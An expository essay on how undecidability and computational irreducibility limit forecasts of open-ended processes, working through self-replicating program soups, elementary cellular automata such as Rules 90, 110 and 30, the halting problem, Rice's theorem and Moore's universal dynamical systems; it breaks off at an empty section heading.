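# Computational irreducibility and undecidability as limits on forecasting open-ended processes

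## Open-ended processes and what it means to forecast them

An open-ended process keeps producing new states or forms without settling down or repeating itself. Biological evolution is the usual example. Researchers have also built artificial ones, in which populations of programs compete for space or a program rewrites its own code. Some of these processes are universal, or Turing-complete, meaning that from a suitable starting state they can carry out any computation that any computer can. Writers on the subject often conclude that the only way to know how a universal process will turn out is to run it.

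That conclusion depends on two ideas. Undecidability, which Alan Turing's 1936 work established, means that no general method answers every question of a certain kind. Computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, means that a process has no shortcut, so computing its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running all million steps. The two ideas rest on different evidence and limit different kinds of forecast, though people often treat them as one.

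### A soup of programs

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that starts with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Of the 256 possible byte values, ten are instructions (move a pointer, add or subtract one, copy a byte, loop) and the rest serve as data. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as a single program, cuts it in half and puts the halves back. Instructions and data share the same memory, so a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. Random mutation also changes bytes at a low rate. The set-up doesn't reward copying and, unlike the older systems Tierra and Avida, doesn't start with a handwritten program that copies itself.

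Even so, in about 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that overwrite their neighbours with copies of themselves took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Few of these takeovers can have come from replicators already present in the starting bytes, since only 3 soups in 1,000 were taken over within the first 128 epochs. In one run that the team traced byte by byte, the key replicator appeared at epoch 2,355, and a new family of replicators later took over.

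Some of an observer's uncertainty about the outcome comes from random pairings and mutations. The team removed this randomness in a further set of runs, with no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, and replicators still took over about half the time. In those runs, the starting bytes determine everything that follows. An observer who knows the bytes, the schedule and the instruction set has all the information needed to determine the outcome. The question is whether that observer has a better way to forecast it than running the simulation.

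### Programs, rules and questions

Computability theory makes this question precise by defining a program as a finite table of instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example for Turing's imaginary device, a head that moves along an endless tape of squares. In state 1, the head prints 0, moves one square to the right and switches to state 2. In state 2, it prints 1, moves one square to the right and switches back to state 1. Each use of the table is one step, and the head's state and the symbol under it fully determine that step. The machine prints 010101 and continues this pattern forever, so we can tell without running it that the millionth square will hold a 1.

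Turing also described a universal machine. One region of its tape holds the instruction table of some other machine, and another holds a record of that machine's tape, head position and state. The universal machine finds the instruction that fits the latest record, writes out the next record, and repeats. A single machine can therefore run any program. Some systems that do not look like computers, including a row of black and white cells, can do the same, so theorems about programs apply to them too.

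More generally, a deterministic process consists of a starting state and a rule that turns each state into the next. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, call it a computable dynamical system when a program can carry out the rule and the starting state has a complete finite description. In such a system, a given state always has the same successor, so if a state recurs, everything after it recurs too. A process with finitely many possible states must therefore end in a cycle, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues assume that a process that never cycles has infinitely many. By this standard the soup only approximates an open-ended process, because it holds 2<sup>26</sup> bits and so has a finite number of possible states, though that number has about twenty million digits.

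A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one program answers every question in it correctly and always finishes. "Is this number prime?" is decidable. A class is semi-decidable if a program confirms every true "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". "Does this process ever enter that state?" is semi-decidable for any computable process, because one can run the process and check whether the state appears. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is semi-decidable but not decidable.

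These terms apply only to classes of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either the program that always prints "yes" or the program that always prints "no" is correct, and the difficulty is knowing which. The class can still be narrow. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) points out that many long-run questions are uncomputable even for one fixed system, such as a universal machine, when only its starting state varies.

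### A rule worked by hand

Much of the research uses a simpler kind of process than the soup. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each of which updates in steps by one fixed rule that looks only at nearby cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* introduces the idea with a row of students, some of whom wear hats. A student wears a hat in the next class if exactly one of the two immediate neighbours wears one now. Write 1 for a hat and 0 for a bare head, and start with a single hat in the middle:

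```
start    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0
step 3   0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
```

At step 1 the middle student has two bareheaded neighbours and takes the hat off. The students on either side each have one hatted neighbour and put hats on. At step 2 the middle student has two hatted neighbours and stays bareheaded. The two students wearing hats each have two bareheaded neighbours and take their hats off, while the next student outward on each side puts one on. Step 3 follows the same rule.

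To number the rule, list the eight possible patterns of left neighbour, cell and right neighbour in a standard order, and write the cell's next value under each:

| Pattern now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 01011010, is 90 in binary (64 + 16 + 8 + 2), so this is Rule 90. Eight entries with two choices each make 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules, which Wolfram called the elementary cellular automata.

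Rule 90 has a shortcut that lets us skip steps. A cell holds a 1 after two steps if exactly one of the cells two places to its left and right held a 1 at the start. The same holds for four steps and four places, eight steps and eight places, and every further power of two. A cell's value after 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) steps therefore depends on only two cells of the starting row. For other times, we combine jumps. A million is the sum of seven different powers of two, so seven jumps reach step one million. If the starting row has a single 1, each jump doubles the number of 1s, so the row at step one million contains exactly 128. Yet Rule 90 looks like noise when it starts from a random row, and Wolfram's classification puts it among the seemingly chaotic rules, so a disorderly appearance is poor evidence that a process has no shortcut.

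Rule 110, whose table is 01101110, differs from Rule 90 in only three of the eight entries. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal.

### Kinds of forecast

"Predicting the process" can mean several things, and an obstacle to one kind of forecast may not affect another. The last column below assumes the process has unlimited space.

| Forecast | Example for a soup | What running the process yields |
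|---|---|---|
| The state at time *t* (a state-at-time question) | Which bytes does it hold after 16,000 epochs? | The answer, at the cost of 16,000 epochs |
| Whether the process ever enters a state (a reachability question) | Will a replicator ever appear? | A "yes" if one appears, otherwise no answer |
| When it enters the state | In which epoch does the first replicator appear? | The epoch, if there is one |
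| A summary quantity | In what share of soups do replicators take over? | An estimate from many runs |
| A guarantee that something never happens | Will no replicator ever appear? | At most a refutation |

State-at-time questions are always decidable for a computable process, since running it settles them, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. Reachability questions have no time limit, so running the process may never settle whether the event happens. Undecidable reachability also limits forecasts of when an event will happen. If a program could supply, for every case, a time by which the event must happen if it happens at all, running the process until that time would settle whether it ever happens. Where reachability is undecidable, therefore, no program can supply such a deadline for every case.

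Summary quantities are often much easier to get. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a direct test for self-replication and measured how long a close variant of the soup takes to produce its first replicator. It took about 2.5 million pairings on average over 100 runs, or 5 million programs tested. They then drew programs at random, without a soup, from a mixture of bytes tuned to favour instructions, and found a replicator about every 94,000 programs. This weakens the earlier suggestion that interaction between programs is an especially good way of finding replicators. The average does not forecast when, or whether, a replicator will arise from a given set of starting bytes. A replicator can also appear and die out without taking over, so a takeover is a separate event with a different waiting time.

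Observing a process, for however long, cannot guarantee what it will do later. A guarantee needs an argument. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried soups in SUBLEQ, a universal language with a single instruction, and saw no replicators arise in billions of executions. Yet a replicator they wrote by hand took over, so the earlier result does not guarantee that replicators will never arise there. Rule 90 offers a small example of a guarantee that doesn't require running the process. If only the middle student starts with a hat, the row is symmetric and stays so at every step. The middle student's two neighbours therefore always match, and the middle student never wears a hat again.

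### Three obstacles to a forecast

The most familiar obstacle is missing information. Random mutation causes it directly, and chaos causes it indirectly, by turning a small error about the present into a large one about the future. In Rule 90, for example, if a forecaster has one cell of the starting row wrong, the error spreads exactly as the single hat did, and after a million steps 128 cells are wrong, scattered across a stretch of two million. With the correct starting row, the jumps described above give every cell. Missing information can therefore spoil a forecast even when the process has an excellent shortcut.

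A system's long-run behaviour can be undecidable even when its initial state is known exactly. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes an imaginary pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990. The digits of the ball's starting position encode the contents of a Turing machine's tape, curved bumpers shift and rewrite those digits as the ball bounces, and the ball leaves the box when the computation stops. Predicting whether the ball ever leaves therefore amounts to solving the halting problem, for which there is no general method. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) quotes the physicist Charles Bennett on how such systems differ from chaotic ones. A chaotic system "exponentially amplifies ignorance of its initial condition", whereas an undecidable one has long-run behaviour that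 is unpredictable "even from total knowledge of the initial condition".

Irreducibility also persists under complete information, but it concerns how much computation a forecast takes. The state of an irreducible process after *n* steps can still be computed, but doing so takes roughly *n* steps of work. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, adopts a loose definition that equates irreducibility with undecidability, and uses the terms interchangeably. That suits the paper's purpose, but a process can have either property without the other. A universal machine can be slowed down so that it acts only at times 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and otherwise just counts. Computing its state at time one million takes only about twenty of the original machine's steps, yet whether it ever halts is still undecidable. Conversely,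 a process with finitely many states must eventually cycle, so its reachability questions are all decidable, but there may be no faster way to answer them than running the process.

### What the evidence can show

Impossibility proofs are the firmest evidence in the field, but they are easy to overinterpret. Nearly all are worst-case results. They show that every method fails on some case, but not how often it fails or whether it fails on the case at hand. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no program can determine for every material, given its full description, whether it has a spectral gap, a minimum energy needed to disturb its lowest-energy state. Theorists may still be able to calculate the gap of copper, as Quanta Magazine notes. Possibility proofs give a method that works for some class of questions. For instance, Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced blocks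 of cells in cellular automata with single summary cells that follow their own exact rule, and did so even for some universal automata.

Computer experiments can measure frequencies, as with the soups, and can discover shortcuts. A search that finds no shortcut is weaker evidence that none exists, since an untried method might find one.

Applying any of this to the actual world requires further premises. Gershenson (2022) writes in *Emergence in artificial life* that in complex systems "there are no shortcuts to the future", because interactions generate information that was absent at the start. The essay assumes, based on earlier work, that such systems are irreducible, but does not prove it. Interaction alone is not enough to make a system irreducible, since the interacting cells in Rule 90 produce intricate patterns for which a shortcut still exists.

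Another premise is that the infinities in the theorems correspond to something real. Moore's pinball needs a starting position specified to infinitely many digits, and even a tape of a hundred squares would require placing the ball to about one part in 10<sup>30</sup>. Software avoids this precision problem but runs in finite memory. Physicists disagree about how much this matters. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, calls the undecidability results profound but says they have no implications for humans, while Moore finds it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. One could in principle settle any question about the soup by following its states until they repeat, but the number of possible states has twenty million digits, so the practical question is whether a faster method exists.

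## Proofs that no general method answers every question about a program

To prove that no program can answer every question of a certain kind, mathematicians usually assume that such a program exists and derive a contradiction. This section covers the halting problem first, which asks whether a given program eventually stops, because most of the later proofs depend on it. Those proofs show that a method for answering some other question could also be used to solve the halting problem, which no method can do for every program.

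### The halting problem

Suppose that a program H takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program would stop on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the standard argument that H cannot exist:

1. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as input to another program or to itself.
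2. Use H to write a new program, Q. When Q receives a program *p*, it uses H to find out whether *p* would stop if *p* received its own text as input.
3. If H answers "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H answers "no", Q stops immediately.
4. Now run Q on its own text. If Q stops, then H must have answered "no", which means that Q does not stop. If Q runs forever, then H must have answered "yes", which means that Q stops.

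Both cases lead to a contradiction. Every part of Q except H is easy to write, so H cannot exist. For any real program offered as H, the argument also produces a specific case that the program answers incorrectly or never answers. Its author could add a special rule for that case, but the amended program would have its own Q, which it would also fail to answer correctly.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks credit with this proof, never mentions halting. Turing's machines print digits forever, and he proved that no method can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. This problem is nearly the same as the halting problem, since one can rewrite any program to print a special symbol just before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the halting version in 1952, and Martin Davis gave it its name in 1958. Turing's version is more natural for forecasting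 because it concerns whether a running process will ever produce a certain thing.

Some programs that never stop are easy to identify because they return to an earlier state, which an observer who records past states will eventually notice. Hamkins and Nenu explain that the difficulty lies entirely with runs that neither stop nor repeat, and open-ended processes have runs of this kind. Even these can be simple. A program that counts upwards forever never repeats a state, but anyone who reads it can see that it will not stop.

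### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice extended the result from halting to almost every question about what a program computes. The function a program computes is the complete table of its inputs and outputs, with a blank wherever the program never finishes. A property of the function is one that programs with the same table either all have or all lack. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial property of the function, no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

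The proof shows that a method for deciding such a property would solve the halting problem:

1. Let NEVER be a program that runs forever on every input, so that its table is entirely blank. Assume that NEVER lacks the property. (If NEVER has it, use the opposite property instead, since a method that decides one also decides the other.)
2. Choose a program A that has the property. One exists because the property is non-trivial.
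3. To find out whether a program *p* stops on an input *x*, write a program B. Given any input *y*, B runs *p* on *x*, discards the result, then runs A on *y* and returns A's output.
4. If *p* stops on *x*, B has the same table as A and therefore has the property. If *p* runs forever, B never reaches A, so its table is blank like NEVER's and it lacks the property.
5. A method that decides the property could therefore examine B, without running it, and reveal whether *p* stops on *x*.

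Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, proves the same result in another way and checks the proof with the proof assistant Rocq. The proof starts from a theorem, completed in 1970, that no method can tell for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients whether it has a whole-number solution. For each equation, Brossard writes two programs that both search for a solution. If they find one, the first starts to behave like a program with the property and the second like a program without it. If the equation has no solution, both search forever and so compute the same function. A method that decided the property would therefore give different answers for the two programs exactly when the equation had a solution. This argument does not require knowing whether NEVER has the property, but it still relies on the theorem about equations,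 whose own proof encodes the running of machines as arithmetic.

Rice's theorem does not cover a program's text or running time. Two programs can compute the same function even if one answers immediately and the other waits 1,000 steps first, so "stops within 1,000 steps" is not a property of the function. One can settle it by running the program for 1,000 steps. However, a question that Rice's theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable for another reason:

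| Question about a program | What it concerns | Does a general method exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it return 0 for at least one input? | The function | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Is its text longer than 1,000 characters? | The text | Yes: count them |
| Does it stop within 1,000 steps on this input? | Running time | Yes: run it for 1,000 steps |
| Does it ever write a 3 in its memory on this input? | The course of the run | No, by a separate reduction from the halting problem |

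The first and last rows are easy to confuse. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives "the machine leaves this part of the memory untouched" as an example of what Rice's theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't apply, because two programs with the same outputs can use their memory differently, although no general method can decide this property either. Most forecasts about processes also concern what happens during the run, so proving them undecidable usually requires a separate reduction.

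### From programs to processes

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, also proved that considering only programs that always finish does not remove this limit. For example, given any program *p* and input *x*, we can write a program S that takes a number *n*, runs *p* on *x* for *n* steps, and returns 1 if *p* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. S always finishes, but it returns 1 for some *n* exactly when *p* eventually stops, so no method can tell, for every S built this way, whether it ever returns 1. If *n* stands for time, S describes a process whose state at any given time is computable, but determining whether that state will ever be 1 is as hard as the halting problem.

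The same difficulty applies to any process that can imitate every program. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) defines a process as universal if there is a universal Turing machine such that, for every starting tape, one can compute a starting state and a target region for the process, and the process enters that region exactly when the machine stops. A method that could always determine whether the process reaches a target would then solve the halting problem, because one could translate any tape into a starting state and target and apply the method. The translation has to be computable. Otherwise one could choose the whole space as the target when the machine stops and an empty region when it does not, and even a process that never changes would count as universal.

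The same reasoning applies to an evolving population. Imagine a ring of 100 places with one organism in each. Genomes can grow to any length, and there are no random mutations. In each generation, the computer runs every organism's genome, which writes one child into the organism's own place, and the parents die. Ninety-nine of the organisms simply copy themselves. To find out whether *p* stops on *x*, design the remaining organism, the founder, as follows:

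1. Its genome contains a copying routine, the text of *p*, and a record of *p*'s memory, which at the start holds only *x*.
2. In each generation, the genome advances the record by one step of *p* and writes a child with the updated record.
3. If the record shows that *p* has stopped, the child also receives a gene that makes it and its descendants write their children over their neighbours, as well as into their own places. These extra copies are written last, so they replace whatever the neighbours have produced.

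The founder's descendants take over the ring if *p* stops on *x*, and otherwise they stay in one place forever. A method that could forecast whether a takeover will ever happen, for every founding population, would therefore solve the halting problem. If the gene instead prevents reproduction, the same argument applies to whether the founder's line dies out.

The rules of this world never change, and only the founder varies. Even the founder's program can stay the same, so that only the data the founder carries needs to change. This is because, as Hamkins and Nenu note, the halting problem for one fixed universal machine is as hard as the halting problem for all machines. The argument assumes there are no mutations, since random changes would corrupt the record. With mutations, either the genome would have to repair its own errors or the question would have to be about probabilities.

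### Systems known to be universal

The founder of the population above carries a computer program. Researchers have also proved that some systems are universal even though their rules are very simple and include no explicit program or memory.

John Conway's Game of Life (1970) runs on an unlimited grid of square cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Conway and colleagues showed that gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can carry signals, and that their collisions can perform the logical operations of a computer. *More Really is Different* (2008) lists Life among the systems that can imitate any Turing machine, along with Rule 110 and Life without Death, a variant in which live cells never die. Because Life can imitate any Turing machine, no method can tell, for every starting pattern,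 whether the pattern that marks the end of a computation will ever appear.

Rule 110 has only a single row of cells, which makes its universality much harder to prove. Cook, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, confirmed Wolfram's 1985 conjecture by showing that Rule 110 can imitate cyclic tag systems, which were already known to be universal. A cyclic tag system has a word of 0s and 1s and a list of strings that it cycles through in order. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the word, and if that symbol was a 1, it adds the current string to the end. With the list "11, 0" and the starting word 1, the word becomes 11, then 10, then 011, then 11, then 111.

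In Rule 110, groups of localized structures moving through a repeating background represent the tag system's symbols. According to Wolfram Science's *The Rule 110 Cellular Automaton*, some groups contain the same four structures and differ only in spacing. When the groups collide, they delete or add symbols as the tag system requires. Richard (2008) later gave another proof, which avoids the long case-by-case arguments of the original.

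In October 2026, Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, built Rule 110 out of even simpler parts. The cells in a row follow Rules 36, 37 and 5 in turn, and the order then repeats. Used alone, each of these rules soon produces a pattern that freezes or oscillates. Rule 36 turns a cell on only if both neighbours differ from it. Rule 37 does the same, but also turns a cell on when it and both neighbours are 0. Rule 5 turns a cell on only if both neighbours are 0. The block 100 stands for a 0 of Rule 110, and the block 000 stands for a 1. If every block starts as 000, the row develops like this:

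```
rule     36 37  5 | 36 37  5
start     0  0  0 |  0  0  0
step 1    0  1  1 |  0  1  1
step 2    1  0  0 |  1  0  0
step 3    1  0  0 |  1  0  0
```

After three steps every block is 100, so every 1 has become a 0. This matches Rule 110, which turns a 1 between two 1s into a 0. The other seven patterns also match, so three steps of the mixture equal one step of Rule 110, and the mixture can carry out any computation that Rule 110 can. The fact that a process has simple parts is therefore no evidence that questions about its long-run behavior are easy to answer.

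Universality does not require many parts either. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, proved that a single particle moving in three dimensions can be universal. Both this result and the imaginary pinball machine are based on the generalized shift, which acts on a row of symbols that is endless in both directions, with a point marking the current position. At each step, the rule replaces a few symbols around the point and then shifts the row left or right by an amount that depends on the symbols it read. In one of Moore's examples, the rule replaces 1.10 with 0.11 and shifts the row one place to the left. The replacement turns …0001.1000… into …0000.1100…, and the shift turns that back into …0001.1000…, so this row is the same after every step.

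A generalized shift can imitate a Turing machine if the row holds the machine's tape, with the state of its head written beside the symbol under the head. The symbols on either side of a fixed position in the row can serve as the digits of two coordinates, so the row also specifies a point in a square. Shifting the row stretches the square in one direction and squeezes it in the other, and a finite set of curved mirrors can do the same to the paths of a bouncing particle. Asking whether the machine stops is then equivalent to asking whether the particle ever enters a particular region. Moore developed the theory further in a longer paper in 1991.

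Moore compares this with the horseshoe map, a standard example of chaos, which only shifts the row by one place at each step. The symbol at position *i* after *t* steps is therefore the one at position *i* + *t* in the starting row. The starting points that eventually return to themselves are also easy to list, because they correspond to repeating rows. For a universal generalized shift, no method can determine whether a given point ever returns to itself, even from its exact coordinates. The average shift over any finite number of steps is computable, but its long-run value is not. In the example Moore simulated, nearby points move apart more slowly than in ordinary chaos, so this kind of unpredictability does not come from the rapid growth of small errors.

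Mathematicians have since extended the idea to fluids. Quanta Magazine describes a 2021 result by Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas, who designed an idealised flow that carries a floating object to a certain region if and only if a chosen computation stops.

### Memory and starting states

An evolving system made of programs is universal only if it has unlimited memory and starting states from which a computation can proceed without other activity destroying it.

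The undecidability result requires unlimited memory. Brossard wrote a short program that searches for whole-number solutions to any equation it receives, and gave it a counter of unlimited size. With a counter of fixed size, the search would eventually run out of numbers and stop, and the result would no longer apply. A 64-bit counter at a billion numbers per second would take about 585 years to run out, so someone watching the program might never notice the difference.

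Real digital-evolution systems have limited memory. In the soup of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, each interaction joins two 64-byte programs, so it has only 128 bytes to work with. A longer computation would have to spread over many programs and survive random pairings and mutations. A universal instruction language does not guarantee that this is possible, because it is universal only when its programs have unlimited memory. Tierra and Avida also run in fixed memory, so if their rules are deterministic, their reachability questions are decidable in principle, like those of any finite process.

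A question about programs with limited memory can still be undecidable if it covers every possible memory size. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot about statements that hold in all finite structures. In the theorem's proof, a complete record of a run that stops fits into a finite table, with a row for each step and a column for each square of tape. Simple rules about neighbouring entries determine whether a table is a correct record. A correct table that ends with the machine stopping exists exactly when the program stops, so no general method can tell whether such rules have a finite solution. Similarly, in the ring of organisms, one can work out whether a founder's descendants will take over under a given limit on genome length, but no method can tell, for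 every founder, whether there is some limit under which they will.

The starting state is harder to judge for a natural or randomly started process. In Life, a finite pattern on an empty grid is enough, but Cook's construction for Rule 110 needs a carefully arranged row that repeats endlessly in both directions. Noronha also tried random starting rows, and in at least 91% of runs with 256 or more blocks, the mixture settled into imitating Rule 110. But a random row of Rule 110 does not necessarily carry out any particular computation. By Noronha's estimate, a row of *L* blocks stays free of lasting faults only if the chance that a random error flips any given cell in one step is below about 0.16/*L*<sup>2</sup>, or about one in six million for 1,000 blocks.

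Moore calls the 1990 systems "somewhat contrived", and the same is true of the founder in the ring. These proofs are worst-case results, so they don't establish how often an evolving population would produce a hard case.

### All programs and this program

The theorems are about all programs or, for a single universal process, all its starting states. Rice noted this limit in 1953, writing that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". One of Brossard's examples is a program that searches for a whole number satisfying *x*<sup>2</sup> + 1 = 0, which will run forever because a square is never negative. Moore's example is a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. In 1990 nobody knew whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles later proved the theorem, which showed, without running the machine, that it will not. Solving such cases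 does not make the halting problem decidable, but general methods do exist for some restricted classes of processes.

The theorems also concern unlimited time. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram says undecidability arises in questions about what happens after perhaps infinitely many steps, such as whether a pattern will die out, repeat or grow forever. He suggests that it may also be undecidable in principle whether an organism will ever stop growing. That suggestion concerns formal models of growth. Running such a model for a century of simulated time would show whether the organism stops growing within a century.

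Undecidability therefore does not support the common conclusion that one can learn how a universal process turns out only by running it. Running the process may never answer a question that has no time limit, and another method might be faster when there is one. *More Really is Different* infers from universality that direct simulation is the only viable general way to predict such systems. Moore similarly says that one cannot jump ahead to see whether the particle ever enters region A, and identifies this with Wolfram's computational irreducibility. Both claims go beyond what the undecidability of the halting problem establishes, because how fast one can compute a state at a given time is a separate question.

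A single yes-or-no question about a single process is never undecidable in this sense, but its answer can still be unprovable. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) uses "undecidable" both for a class of questions that no program can answer and for a statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute, because the two usually occur together. The halting problem, for example, leads to unprovable statements. Suppose a reliable set of axioms could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. To find out whether a program stops, one could run it while going through all the proofs one by one. Either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would turn up, and this would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So for any reliable set of axioms whose proofs a program can list, there is a program that runs forever but cannot be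 proved to do so from those axioms.

One can write down such a program. Let C be a program that goes through all the proofs that follow from a standard set of axioms for mathematics and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, C runs forever. But Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that C runs forever. A universal process can imitate C. If X is the state that corresponds to C stopping, then the forecast "this process will never reach state X" is true, but those axioms cannot prove it. A stronger set of axioms may be able to. Only forecasts that a process will never reach a state have this problem, because if the process does reach the state, the record of the run up to that point is a proof.

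## Proofs and conjectures about whether a process can be predicted faster than it runs

Running a computable process always reveals its state at a given step, so the remaining question is how quickly that state can be computed. A forecaster who wants the state after a million steps would like to compute it in a thousand steps, or twenty. Some processes allow this, but Wolfram has argued since 1985 that most processes with complicated behaviour do not. Theorems support part of his argument for universal machines, though nobody has proved it for the simple rules that inspired it.

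### Wolfram's claim

Much of theoretical physics consists of finding calculations that are shorter than the processes they describe. An astronomer can work out where an idealised planet will be in a thousand years without tracing every orbit. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argues that such shortcuts work only when the calculation is more sophisticated than any the physical system itself can perform. But the computer making the prediction is also a physical system, and Wolfram expects no physical system to be more powerful than a universal computer. A system that can act as a universal computer would therefore have no such shortcut, and the only way to find out what it does would be to simulate or watch it.

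Wolfram also predicts that most chaotic-looking cellular automata are irreducible even if they are not universal, since a system that can't perform every computation may still perform some that have no shortcut. He suggests that irreducibility is common in physics too. His evidence for both claims is a survey of simple rules. In a figure showing patterns from seven cellular automata, he describes the last four as "probably computationally irreducible". He adds that researchers study many systems only by simulation and know few shortcuts for them.

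*A New Kind of Science* (2002) surveys many more rules and derives irreducibility from a broader conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform computations of equal sophistication, so a forecaster's computer has no advantage over the process being predicted. Wolfram concludes that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps" as the system itself. He judges individual systems mainly by looking at pictures of them, and calls many of them "no doubt computationally irreducible".

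However, equally sophisticated computations can differ in speed, since a slow program and a fast one can compute the same function on the same universal computer. Pictures of a process are also unreliable evidence of irreducibility, because Rule 90 looks noisy but is easy to predict.

### Rules with a shortcut and a rule without a known one

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, compare the cost of simulating an automaton with the cost of writing its *n*th row directly. Two of their examples, Rules 158 and 30, have the tables 10011110 and 00011110. These differ only in what happens to a 1 between two other 1s, which Rule 158 keeps and Rule 30 turns into a 0. From a single 1 they develop like this:

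```
             Rule 158         Rule 30
start            1                1
step 1          111              111
step 2         11101            11001
step 3        1110011          1101111
step 4       111011101        110010001
step 5      11100110011      11011110111
```

After *n* steps the row is 2*n* + 1 cells wide, so simulating *n* steps one cell at a time takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> updates, or a trillion for a million steps. This is unnecessary for Rule 158 because its rows follow a repeating pattern. Even-numbered rows are copies of 1110 followed by a final 1, and odd-numbered rows are 111 followed by copies of 0011. Row one million is therefore 500,000 copies of 1110 and then a 1. Writing it down takes about two million operations, and no method could take many fewer because the row has that many cells.

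Rule 90 also lets one compute row *n* in about *n* steps, using the jumps by powers of two. For example, row 5 is four rows after row 1, which is 101. A jump of four rows puts one copy of 101 four cells to the left and another four cells to the right, which gives 10100000101. Computing a single cell takes only about log *n* steps.

Nobody knows a comparable method for Rule 30. Zwirn and Delahaye put such automata in a separate class, with a question mark for the amount of computation needed to find the *n*th row directly, and ask whether the class really has any members.

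### The Rule 30 prize questions

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered a total of $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30. This column is the sequence of values the middle cell takes when the first row contains a single 1, and it begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Papers from 2026 still treat all three questions as open.

The first problem is whether the column ever starts to repeat. It does not become periodic within the first billion steps, but it could still do so later. Mathematicians have made some progress by running the rule sideways. In Rule 30, a cell's next value, its present value and its right neighbour's present value together determine its left neighbour's present value. Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left. If both were periodic, the whole pattern to their left would be too, which the starting row rules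 out. Erica Jen used this in 1986 to show that at most one column can become periodic.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) uses the same trick to prove a further result. If the centre cell stays 0 forever, the right half of the starting row determines the left half cell by cell, and the left half must contain infinitely many 1s unless the whole row is empty. A nonempty row with finitely many 1s therefore can't keep its centre at 0. A similar argument rules out a centre that stays 1, as Jen's work had already done. So no column can settle on a single value, but every period of two or more remains open.

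The second question is whether 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run. The first billion entries contain 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) shows that if the starting row is random, every cell has exactly a 50% chance of being 1 at every step. Rule 30 either keeps or flips the left neighbour's value, depending on the other two cells. Because the left neighbour is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever those two cells are, so is the new value. The result doesn't apply to the prize question, which starts from a single 1 rather than a random row.

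The third question is whether computing the *n*th entry of the column takes at least about *n* steps. Running the rule takes about *n*<sup>2</sup>, so a much faster method could exist even if the answer is yes. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that any method that improves on *n*<sup>2</sup> would therefore be of interest, but it proves no lower limit on the number of steps.

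Some cells of the pattern do have a shortcut. Every diagonal parallel to an edge of the pattern eventually repeats, and Nersissian (2026) proves in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* that the periods grow without limit as the diagonals get deeper. On one side of the pattern, each diagonal has a formula that gives any of its cells from the binary digits of the step number, without simulation. But the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, so each of its cells has a different formula, and the formulas grow quickly. Uncompressed, the formula for the 20th diagonal has 105 terms and the formula for the 44th has 64,939. Wolfram pointed out in 2002 that some formula for a process's outcome always exists, but that it is a shortcut only if it is easy to evaluate. Whether much shorter formulas exist for Rule 30 is unknown.

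### Steps, seconds and copies

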